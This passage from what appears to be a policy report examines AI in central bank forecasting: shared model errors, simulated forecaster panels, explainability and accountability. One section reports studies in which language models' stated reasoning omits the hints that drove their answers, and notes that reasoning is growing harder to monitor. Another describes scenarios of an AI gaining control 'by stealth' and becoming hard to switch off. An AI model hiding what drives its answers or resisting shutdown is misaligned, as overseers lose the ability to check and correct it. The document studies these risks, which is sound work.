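These percentages are not the r in the variance formula. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A third test by Kim and colleagues measured a correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited various jobs, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Part of this may come from the researchers' ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

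Forecasts of real events are closer to a central bank's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it hardly changed after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably memorised. By the variance formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

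Spiro contrasts the correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, but those lower figures come from other research on other questions. The 0.77 is within the range of 0.58 to 0.84 for professional economists, and some of it must come from events that nobody could have predicted.

Still, the models shared some avoidable mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of an event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared error was about 0.175, while the Metaculus crowd's was 0.084 on the same questions, so roughly half of the models' error was avoidable. The comparison favours the crowd somewhat, because its members could follow the news, while the models received only each question and its background.

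Newer models also resemble one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 113 events and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, although American companies made the first two and a Chinese company made the third. Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

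The researchers then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among the models. The best team took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Teams were scored on a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, even though Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The sample is small and the researchers did not calculate margins of error, so they treat the order of these contributions as more reliable than their size.

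### Simulated panels of forecasters

A bank might try to get varied answers from one language model by asking it to play different economists. Two attempts to reproduce official surveys this way led to different conclusions about how well it works.

*Prompting for Policy*, a paper by economists at Italy's central bank, used GPT-4o to simulate 2,368 experts from written descriptions, each answering 50 rounds of the ECB's survey of professional forecasters. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the forecasts within a round, in percentage points.

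| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| GDP growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.046 | 0.296 |

*Prompting for Policy* used a model to simulate 2,368 experts. In a typical round, at least half of them gave exactly the same inflation forecast, so the group was in effect one forecaster with a little random variation. The paper also ran the model without the expert descriptions and found no significant difference in accuracy.

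In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) used the smaller GPT-4o mini to simulate a panel based on the education, jobs and employers of real participants in the US survey. The simulated forecasts varied less than the human ones for unemployment one quarter ahead, with a standard deviation 0.15 points lower. But they varied more for consumer price inflation, with a standard deviation 0.57 points higher one quarter ahead and 0.04 points higher a year ahead. In a summary of the work, Hansen and colleagues describe the panel as reproducing the human survey's "cross-sectional dispersion", meaning the disagreement among forecasters at one time.

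The different measures may explain some of the conflict. The figures from Hansen and colleagues may combine all quarters from 1999 to 2023. If so, they also reflect how far forecasts moved over time, and the simulated panel's short-term inflation forecasts did react more strongly to booms and recessions. The Italian figures measure disagreement within each round, which is more relevant to a bank that wants a second opinion.

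Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, also found that expectations varied less among simulated households and experts than among real ones, although the simulation reproduced some important differences between people. Using several models does not fully solve this problem. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that polling many models cannot replace real respondents, and that simulations are most reliable when they use answers from the same survey.

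### Copying between people and models

Hansen and colleagues gave their simulated forecasters the human panel's median forecast from the previous quarter. When they removed the personal details and current data but kept this median, the error in the estimate of current real GDP rose to 1.4 times its original size. When they removed the median as well, the error rose to 7.6 times the original, because the model was estimating GDP in dollars and no longer had any figures indicating the size of the economy. For inflation, removing everything raised the error by only 9 per cent for the current quarter and 13 per cent for a year ahead.

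The simulated panel's GDP forecasts are therefore partly copies of human ones. If economists in the real survey began to consult such a model, their answers would shape the next median, which would go back into the model. Last quarter's consensus would then influence the new one both through the economists' own memory and through the model.

Spiro looked for signs that people already copy AI in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the language models, but they also moved towards the truth, which can explain the shift. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd closed about 2 per cent of its distance from the models' forecasts, with an uncertainty range of −3 to 7 per cent. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters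 were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

AI systems may copy one another less than people do. In a classic experiment on herding, each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. After a few purchases in a row, a trader may buy even if the private clue suggests selling, so later traders learn nothing from the purchase. Economists call this an information cascade. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), Hansen and Lee repeated such an experiment in 2025 with language models in place of finance professionals. The models followed their own clue 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'.

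In this experiment, each model received a separate clue. In practice, many institutions would give the same model the same inflation release, so their forecasts would agree even if no institution copied another.

### Shared methods and suppliers at central banks

The ECB and the Czech National Bank already use the same method, quantile regression forests, to forecast inflation. They use different indicators and inflation histories, so many of their errors should differ, but both forecasts would be too low in an inflation surge larger than any in their training data. Using another method would not necessarily help, since the Czech bank's linear models missed the last surge too.

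Institutions also share suppliers. Economists at the central banks of Czechia, Colombia and Italy, and at the Federal Reserve Banks of San Francisco and Richmond, have run forecasting experiments with OpenAI's models. These were research projects, and they do not show that any rate decision depended on OpenAI. The survey of regulators and financial firms found that 69 per cent relied on the company, but respondents could have been using it for anything from translation to credit scoring.

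A common supplier creates risks beyond shared mistakes. If the supplier has an outage, many institutions lose the tool on the same day. If it replaces a model with a new version, their estimates may all shift in the same week, and a committee could mistake the shift for news about the economy. Staff can guard against this misreading by running both versions on the same data before they switch.

Researchers could compare central banks' errors to learn whether AI has made them more alike, but that would take many years. With 15 quarters of data and a true correlation of 0.6, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3. Researchers could get a quicker answer by giving several banks' models the same data on the same day and comparing their forecasts, without waiting for the outcomes.

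Such a test might miss the most dangerous similarity. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that models which summarise the state of a market in similar ways tend to neglect the same signals. Their forecasts can differ in calm times, when those signals hardly matter, but go wrong together under stress. The argument is theoretical, but it is a reason for banks to include invented crises in the test.

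### Markets that read a statement with the same model

Traders can use language models to judge whether a central bank's statement hints at higher interest rates. Suppose that 100 traders each misjudge the implied rate by 0.10 percentage points on average, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the market as a whole is typically wrong by 0.01 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is typically wrong by about 0.08. The central bank may then treat the movement in interest rates as the market's view of the economy, even though much of it comes from one model's error in interpreting a sentence.

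As chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Gary Gensler warned of this kind of herding, in which traders act alike because they are "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator" (quoted in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). The paper distinguishes this from AI systems converging deliberately because they benefit from matching each other. Giving institutions different models would reduce the first problem but might not stop the second.

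Theorists disagree about whether wider use of AI always increases risk. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Meng and Chen in which risk grows faster than the share of investors using AI. Meng and Chen checked this prediction against American institutions' reported shareholdings. The paper also presents its own model of how US interest rates affect other countries, in which the effects of similar forecast errors among investors change direction with economic conditions.

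### What the Financial Stability Board and the Bank of England have warned

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, listed AI risks in a report in November 2024. The risks included dependence on a few suppliers and "market correlations", according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. The article also noted that data on how firms use AI is limited.

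In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (2025) published a further report, with a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers and how easily firms could replace them. The report did not establish how large the danger of herding was. The Board listed supplier dependence and market correlations among the weaknesses that are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are scarce. By August 2026, its emphasis had moved to cyber attacks and the resilience of critical suppliers, which its chair, Andrew Bailey, stressed in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

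The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, set out its approach to AI in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025. The committee explained that firms' collective behaviour can create risks even when each firm manages its own risks well. In March 2026, it judged that AI risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*).

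Members of parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected this in a letter published on 16 April 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). She said the Bank was running simulations, which would focus on herding that could worsen a market sell-off.

The mechanism behind these warnings is plausible, but work to measure it is still at an early stage. The warnings concern banks, traders and payment firms, but a central bank could apply the same reasoning to its own staff forecasts, where it controls the models and could collect data much more easily.

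### Human forecasters share errors too

Economists as a group underestimated the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, and AI was not the cause. Czech market analysts and the Czech National Bank's core model, for example, both missed it badly. Disagreement among forecasters offers little protection when all their forecasts are far too low.

The ECB's survey shows how little. For any set of forecasts,

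squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

Human forecasts of next year's inflation typically had a standard deviation of 0.243 points, so their variety reduced the squared error by about 0.06. From 2013 to 2023 the panel's median missed by 1.00 point on average, which means a squared error of at least 1, so variety removed only around 6 per cent of the squared error. The panel simulated with GPT-4o had almost no variety and missed by 0.95 points, although the model may have memorised outcomes from some of those years.

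An AI forecast can make a group of forecasters more diverse. If 20 economists again each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average forecast has an error variance of 0.62. Adding more economists like them could not bring it below 0.60. But adding one AI forecast that is as accurate as a single economist and has a correlation of only 0.3 with each of them reduces the variance to 0.52, if the AI forecast gets a weight of about 31 per cent. If its correlation with them is also 0.6, it reduces the variance no more than a twenty-first economist would.

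The ECB's forest usually moves closely with the staff forecast, so it probably offers little of this benefit except in quarters when the two differ.

Choosing models by accuracy alone tends to reduce variety, because the most accurate language models also share the most errors. A bank could instead choose the model that most improves the average of the forecasts it already has. Aitchison and colleagues used this approach and found that Grok was the hardest model to replace. The bank's economists would also need to record their own forecasts before seeing the model's, since adjusting towards the model's figure would make their errors more correlated with its errors and reduce the gain from averaging.

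## Whether officials can understand and challenge what a model tells them

When a model's forecast differs from the staff's, a committee needs more than the two numbers to decide which to believe. The economist Philippe Goulet Coulombe (2022) suggested in *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow* that decision makers arguably care more about the interpretation of a forecast than about the forecast itself, and gave inflation as an example.

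A good explanation identifies the main drivers of the forecast, because the right response to 5 per cent inflation depends on whether energy bills or wages are causing it. It also indicates what would change the forecast, so the committee knows which news to watch for before its next meeting. It has to hold up under public questioning too, because a governor who tells members of parliament that mortgages went up because a random forest predicted inflation will be asked why the model predicted it.

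### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

A common way to explain a machine-learning forecast is with Shapley values, which divide it among the inputs by averaging what each adds. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to share the gains of a group among its members. Suppose a model forecasts inflation from wages and energy prices, both of which are unusually high:

| Inputs the model receives | Forecast (per cent) |
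|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Wages only | 2.6 |
| Energy only | 2.3 |
| Both | 3.1 |

If wages enter first, they add 0.6 points and energy then adds 0.5. If energy enters first, it adds 0.3 and wages then add 0.8. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution across the two orders, which is 0.7 for wages and 0.4 for energy. Together they account for the 1.1-point difference between 2.0 and 3.1. With 60 inputs there are about a billion billion combinations, so software estimates the values from a sample of them.

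Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from past data. The 2.0 is therefore roughly what the model forecasts in an average month.

The separate effects of wages and energy add up to only 0.9 points. The other 0.2 appears only when both are high, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. This matters when a committee asks what would change the forecast. If energy prices returned to normal, the model's forecast would fall by 0.5 points to 2.6 per cent, which is more than energy's Shapley value of 0.4.

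Shapley values describe how a model uses its inputs and do not establish what caused inflation. Suppose that wages rose only because unions demanded compensation for higher energy bills. Without the energy shock, both inputs would have been normal and the forecast would have been 2.0, so energy caused all 1.1 points of the increase. The Shapley values would still attribute 0.7 points to wages, and a committee that read them as causes would wrongly blame the labour market for most of the increase.

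Correlated inputs make Shapley values even more misleading. Suppose the model also receives a second wage series that has always moved in step with the first. If the model uses only the first series, that series has a Shapley value of 0.7. If it uses the average of the two, its forecasts are exactly the same, but each wage series has a value of 0.35 and energy ranks first at 0.4.

Adding up the two wage values restores the order, but when many indicators overlap, somebody has to decide which ones belong together. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) noted in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* that even in a simple linear regression, the effect of one variable becomes nearly meaningless if there are 150 correlated ones. That effect measures what happens when one variable changes and all the others stay the same, but in a real economy wages do not jump while spending,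 prices and tax receipts stay the same. Shapley software often runs the model on hypothetical months like this, even though the training data contain no examples of them.

Economists can also build the grouping into the model. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo of the Bank of England sort the inputs into blocks and use economic theory to fix the direction in which an input may move the forecast. This lets them separate the contributions of supply and demand to inflation. The explanation depends on the theory, however, and a mistaken constraint could produce a bad forecast that still comes with a clear explanation.

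### A workflow tested on US unemployment

In *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2022), also of the Bank of England, set out a procedure for institutions that want to use machine learning and still explain their decisions. They insist on explanations partly because a model can pick up a false relationship in the data, which staff often cannot detect unless they understand the model well.

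Their procedure first compares the model with simpler methods, since a model that forecasts no better is not worth explaining. They forecast the change in US unemployment a year ahead, for 359 months from 1990 to 2019, using past unemployment and nine other hand-picked indicators. The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points for five of the nine models. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Ridge regression is a linear model that keeps its coefficients small.

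| Model | Whole period | From September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.718 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.762 |
| Formula using only past unemployment | 0.608 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.886 |

Gradient boosting beat ridge regression by 13 per cent. It also beat the formula that uses only past unemployment by 8 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The formula can be explained in a sentence, so a bank would have to ask whether an uncertain 8 per cent improvement justifies using a model that is harder to explain.

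Buckmann and Joseph calculated Shapley values for every forecast and plotted them against the inputs. Ridge regression had learned that unemployment falls in proportion as the stock market rises. The machine-learning models predicted a large rise in unemployment after a large fall in share prices, but only a small improvement after a large gain. Four machine-learning methods produced very similar curves, which the researchers took as a sign that the curves are meaningful. But all four were trained on the same data and could have learned the same coincidence. The researchers described the curves as "not causal" and suggested using structural models to investigate them.

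The last step tests whether the contributions were any use. They treat each input's Shapley values as a variable and run an ordinary regression of actual unemployment on them:

outcome = constant + β₁ × contribution of input 1 + β₂ × contribution of input 2 + … + error

A β clearly above zero means that unemployment tended to be higher when that input pushed the forecast up. If β is near zero or negative, the model used the input without benefit, and staff have reason to distrust any explanation they have given of its role.

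Retraining a model on the same data can also change a bank's explanation of a forecast if that explanation relies on a single version of the model. Random forests and neural networks involve chance, so each training run produces a somewhat different model. Buckmann and Joseph dealt with this by averaging many versions.

They also marked each chart with its intended audience. Decision makers would see the errors, a ranking of inputs for the best model, and one model's curves if these proved robust. Only the analysts would see the comparison between methods. This keeps briefings short, but a committee then depends on its staff to report when the methods disagree.

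Buckmann and Joseph concluded that a small set of inputs chosen by experts gives the best balance between accuracy and clarity. The ECB's forest model uses about 60 inputs, but Arce and colleagues could still identify wages and selling price expectations as the main drivers of the revisions to core inflation forecasts in 2025.

### Explaining a forecast by the episodes it resembles

Officials often argue about forecasts by analogy, asking whether the present is more like the 1970s or like 2008. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues showed that they can put a machine-learning forecast in the same terms, because it equals a weighted sum of past outcomes:

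forecast = weight₁ × outcome in period 1 + weight₂ × outcome in period 2 + …

As in the ECB's forest, the weight on a past quarter depends on how closely it resembles the present by the model's own measure. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also recovered such weights for other models, including neural networks. The last layer of a typical forecasting network is a linear regression on signals from the earlier layers, so the researchers could hold those signals fixed and use the same algebra as for ridge regression.

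Officials can discuss a few hundred past quarters more easily than 150 correlated indicators, because they know what happened in those quarters. A random forest never gives a past quarter a negative weight, but some other models can, and a negative weight means the model treats that quarter as the opposite of the present.

This happened in forecasts of US inflation for the third quarter of 2020. Oil prices had just collapsed, as they had at the end of 2008, so the models put a great deal of weight on that quarter. Some also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s. All of them forecast less than the actual figure of 4.5 per cent, and some forecast −5 per cent. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

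| Past period | Inflation then (per cent) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 | −9 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Calm quarters | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Late 1970s | 12 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Forecast | | | −5.5 |

A committee member can object to the third row without knowing statistics. The pandemic was unlike the late 1970s, but it does not follow that prices would fall. Without that row the forecast is −3.1 per cent, and in the real case removing such inferences brought the forecasts much closer to the outcome. Officials could also remove episodes because they give unwelcome answers, so a bank would do well to record each objection before the outcome is known.

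The models' inflation forecasts differed in the first half of 2021. A standard neural network, ridge regression and boosted trees relied on the years before the pandemic and forecast inflation slightly above 2 per cent. A more specialised neural network gave weight to one of the 1970s inflation surges in the first quarter of 2021 and to both by the second quarter. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that, by mid-2021, this information would have given an analyst numerical support for expecting high inflation to return. But the analyst would also have had the lower forecasts, and no way of knowing which model to trust. Because the method showed which past periods each forecast relied on, economists could debate whether 2021 was more like the 2010s or the 1970s.

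Analogies can also mislead. After the Federal Reserve raised rates rapidly, several models predicted a significant US contraction in 2022 because earlier rounds of rate rises had ended in recession, but none occurred. In 2024 a random forest put the probability of recession at nearly 70 per cent, based on the 2008 crisis and past rate rises, and two models forecast a mild contraction for the first quarter of 2025. Output did fall slightly that quarter, but mainly because companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs. An accuracy table would count those two forecasts as successes, although the past episodes they were based on had little to do with what happened.

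More recently, *LGB+* (2026) used the method to explain a forecast of the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates at the end of 2024. The five quarters with the most weight came from 1980, 1981 and 2001, when interest rates swung sharply. An official might reasonably ask how relevant 1981 is to 2024, since the Federal Reserve's rate reached about 19 per cent in 1981 and was around 5 per cent in 2024.

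### Language models that sort the news or cite their sources

In *Parsing the pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) at the BIS gave a language model thousands of small tasks that people can check, rather than producing a list of Shapley values for every word in a briefing, which would be of little use to a committee. They used about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from January 2000 to April 2025 to estimate whether demand or supply was driving US growth and inflation. Central banks need to know this because higher interest rates can reduce excess demand but cannot repair a supply chain.

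OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini first picked out 47,000 articles about growth and 28,000 about inflation. GPT-5 mini then classified each one by whether it described rising or falling pressure, whether the cause was demand, supply or both, and the narrower cause, such as fiscal policy or commodity prices. Each classification counts as +1 for rising pressure or −1 for falling pressure. If 12 articles describe strong demand raising inflation, 3 describe weak demand lowering it and 7 describe supply problems raising it, the demand score is 9, the supply score is 7 and the index is 16.

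The index rose sharply in early 2025, almost entirely because of articles about tariffs. An official who doubts this can read the articles, which is a more direct check than any Shapley value allows. But the index counts articles without measuring the size of an effect, so twenty articles about tariffs add twenty points whether tariffs raise prices by 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent.

Kwon and colleagues reviewed 300 of the model's classifications by hand and found 92 per cent correct, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Fewer than 2 per cent had the wrong direction. Most of the other errors were failed requests or disagreements about the narrower cause, which is the part of the classification a committee would quote in an explanation.

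They also found that the demand scores for growth and inflation moved together (a correlation of 0.78), while the supply scores moved in opposite directions (−0.55). They regard this as a check on the method because the growth and inflation scores came from separate runs. But the instructions defined demand as whatever pushes growth and inflation in the same direction, and supply as whatever pushes them in opposite directions, so part of the pattern follows from the definitions.

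Better evidence comes from comparing the results with two model-based estimates of demand and supply, which were broadly similar. The researchers submitted each article separately, but GPT-5 mini had probably learned in training what caused the 2021 inflation surge, and this may have helped it. In *All shocks are different* (Bucur and Hill, 2025), two Bank of England economists propose a related way to break down language models' readings of text.

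In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with LLM Speaking Fed's Dialect*, Oh, Shintani and Goshima (2026), one of whom works at the Bank of Japan, describe a framework that adapts a language model to the Federal Reserve's vocabulary and links its inflation forecasts to specific elements of the Federal Reserve's communications. So far they have set out only the design, but they plan to compare the framework with a formula that uses only past inflation. The links would let officials read the passage linked to a forecast, but staff would have to delete the passage and run the forecast again to find out whether it influenced the number.

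### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

Staff can also ask a language model to explain a forecast it has made. The reply may read like a good staff memo, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and it may not describe how the model produced the forecast.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) documents a small mismatch between how a model computed an answer and how it explained it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of internal signals estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

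In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an official should not assume that a longer explanation discloses more.

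A finance ministry could run the same test by adding a line to a briefing saying that the minister hopes for 2 per cent growth. If the model's forecast changes, its explanation should mention the minister's hope.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without giving them hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model usually failed to mention the hints in the earlier test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can still omit what influenced its answer.

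Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI systems are doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Changing a model's inputs is a better way to check its explanation than judging how plausible the explanation sounds. If the explanation attributes an inflation forecast to wages, staff can replace the wage figures with normal ones and run the model again several times. If the forecast stays the same, the explanation was wrong.

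### How people handle automated advice

Even a correct explanation helps only if the people who receive it can use it to catch mistakes. Most experiments on this come from other fields, and one of the clearest tested experts on their normal work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

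| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. An economist reviewing a forecast has more time than they did, but cannot check the forecast against next year's inflation the way a radiologist can check a suggestion against the scan.

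Showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see the model's formula and others could not. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A committee given a full page of Shapley values may miss errors for the same reason.

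People can also trust models too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked all participants whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. In a follow-up by the same researchers, about a third of participants chose a model they could not alter, but about three quarters chose one whose forecasts they could adjust slightly. Control made people more willing to use the model, but this doesn't show that it made them better at finding errors.

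People tend to accept individual suggestions from a model that they cannot easily check, then lose trust in the model after an error they can see. In monetary policy, an error may take a year or two to appear, so a committee could rely on a faulty model for a long time and then abandon it after one large, obvious error, perhaps just when retraining has improved it.

Evidence on forecasters is more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast six real events. Some could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant told to follow good forecasting practice, others had one told to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often such events usually happen), and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. Without one question that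 had extreme results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the flawed one by 29 per cent. People may have corrected for some of the flawed assistant's defects, or its advice may still have been better than their own first guess. The experiment does not show which, and its participants were not central bank economists.

Company forecasters offer a closer parallel because they adjust a computer's figures as part of their job. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made it worse. A large change usually needs a specific reason, such as a planned promotion. This evidence suggests that economists should leave a model's forecast alone unless they know something the model leaves out.

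A central bank could test whether a model's explanations help its staff catch errors. It might give two groups the same forecast with a planted error, such as a wage series in the wrong units, give only one group the model's explanation, and count how many people in each group find the error.

### Trust earned in quiet years

In 2020 Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann argued in VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* that institutions will gradually come to trust AI for good reasons, and that this trust is the danger. They imagined a Bank of England system called BoB that begins with simple tasks, does them well and cheaply, and is given more responsibility. Officials neglect other preparations because BoB performs well on 999 days out of 1,000. If BoB then does something unacceptable in a crisis, they may no longer be able to switch it off safely.

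The economists' example of unacceptable behaviour is EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the fleet fast. A human admiral doesn't need to be told not to do that. People trust one another's decisions partly because they share such values, and the economists argued that a machine with fixed objectives provides no similar basis for trust.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson et al., 2022) argues that an AI system has little relevant data to learn from about crises, because they are rare and each differs from the last. In quiet years the system has plenty of data and constant practice, and after many successes officials may stop insisting on explanations. They would need those explanations most in a crisis.

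A good record in quiet years is poor evidence that a model will work in a crisis. Suppose that half of all candidate models would fail in a crisis, and that those models forecast quiet quarters just as well as the others. A bank picks one and sees 40 good quarters in a row. The chance that its model would fail in a crisis is still one half, because both kinds would have produced the same record, but the staff have had ten years to grow more confident in it. The radiologists' experiment followed a similar sequence on a small scale, with ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

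The argument applies more to financial crises than to interest rates. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann expected AI to help with monetary policy by collecting data and forecasting, and warned mainly about its use by the authorities responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. An inflation forecast comes out every quarter and people can check it, while a banking crisis may come once in a generation. But monetary policy has rare events too, such as the inflation surge that the Czech forest model missed.

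AI could gain control without anyone deciding to hand it over. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expected AI to take over higher functions "by stealth", even where the authorities prefer caution, because it saves money and performs well. Surveys of central banks do not yet confirm this prediction for rate decisions. A bank can guard against losing control this way by keeping a second method in regular use and by practising, at least once a year, preparing a decision with the AI switched off.

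### Are structural models and committees any easier to explain?

Defenders of AI can reply that officials already depend on models they do not fully understand. FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main structural model of the US economy, has hundreds of equations, and few committee members could trace a forecast through them. Buckmann and Joseph cite the point that a linear model with many inputs is not necessarily easier to interpret than a small neural network with few.

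People can give wrong explanations of their own choices too. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. In many other cases they justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising features that only the wrong face had. A committee member's published reasons for a rate rise may also be partly made up after the decision.

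This reply is right that AI should not have to meet a standard nobody else meets, but it is a weaker argument for treating all opaque advice alike. Once the Czech board had identified what its structural model left out in 2022, economists could in principle add it to the equations and solve them again. With a language model, staff can add a missing fact to the briefing, but they cannot inspect how much weight the model gives it. Senior officials therefore need to understand how AI advice differs from a human specialist's, as VoxEU's *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* argues. For example, a specialist asked about something beyond their expertise will often hesitate, and colleagues can hear it.

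In one respect, AI is easier to question than people are. Staff can run a model on the same briefing a hundred times, changing one fact each time, if they have kept the briefing and the supplier has not withdrawn that version of the model. By contrast, the Bank of England cannot repeat its November 2026 meeting without the energy figures to see how the nine members would have voted.

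## Rules on who answers for AI-assisted policy judgment

Central bankers can make mortgages more expensive for millions of families, and voters cannot remove them for it. Democracies accept this on certain conditions, many of which concern how central bankers explain their decisions. AI weakens some of these conditions and hardly affects others.

### Why unelected officials may set interest rates

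In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that politicians should hand a power to an independent agency only if they can state the goal clearly and the public's wishes about it are fairly stable. Another condition is that politicians have trouble keeping their own promises about the goal, as they do when a little extra inflation would help them before an election. Tucker also says the agency needs tools that work and should not have to make big choices about which groups gain and which lose.

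Tucker also set conditions for how the agency operates. The law should define its powers and procedures, and the agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion. It should release enough information for parliament to judge its work, and everyone should know in advance what it may do in an emergency. Tucker favours committees in which each member has one vote.

Mustacchi notes that the ECB describes accountability as the necessary counterpart to its independence. The ECB explains itself mainly to the European Parliament, where a committee normally questions its president four times a year. Members can criticise the president but cannot reverse a rate decision or dismiss anyone for it, so explanation is most of what the public gets in return for giving up control.

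Using AI does most harm to the published reasons for a decision, and does not change the legal goal, the appointments or the votes. If staff cannot explain why a model forecast 3 per cent inflation, the committee's account of its decision includes a step that nobody can defend at a hearing. AI can also make it unclear who made the choices about winners and losers, for example if a programmer chose the weight on lost output. The committee may also become less useful. Nine votes protect against one person's mistake only if the members form their own views, which is harder when one model has shaped every briefing.

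### Ministers, budget offices and fiscal councils

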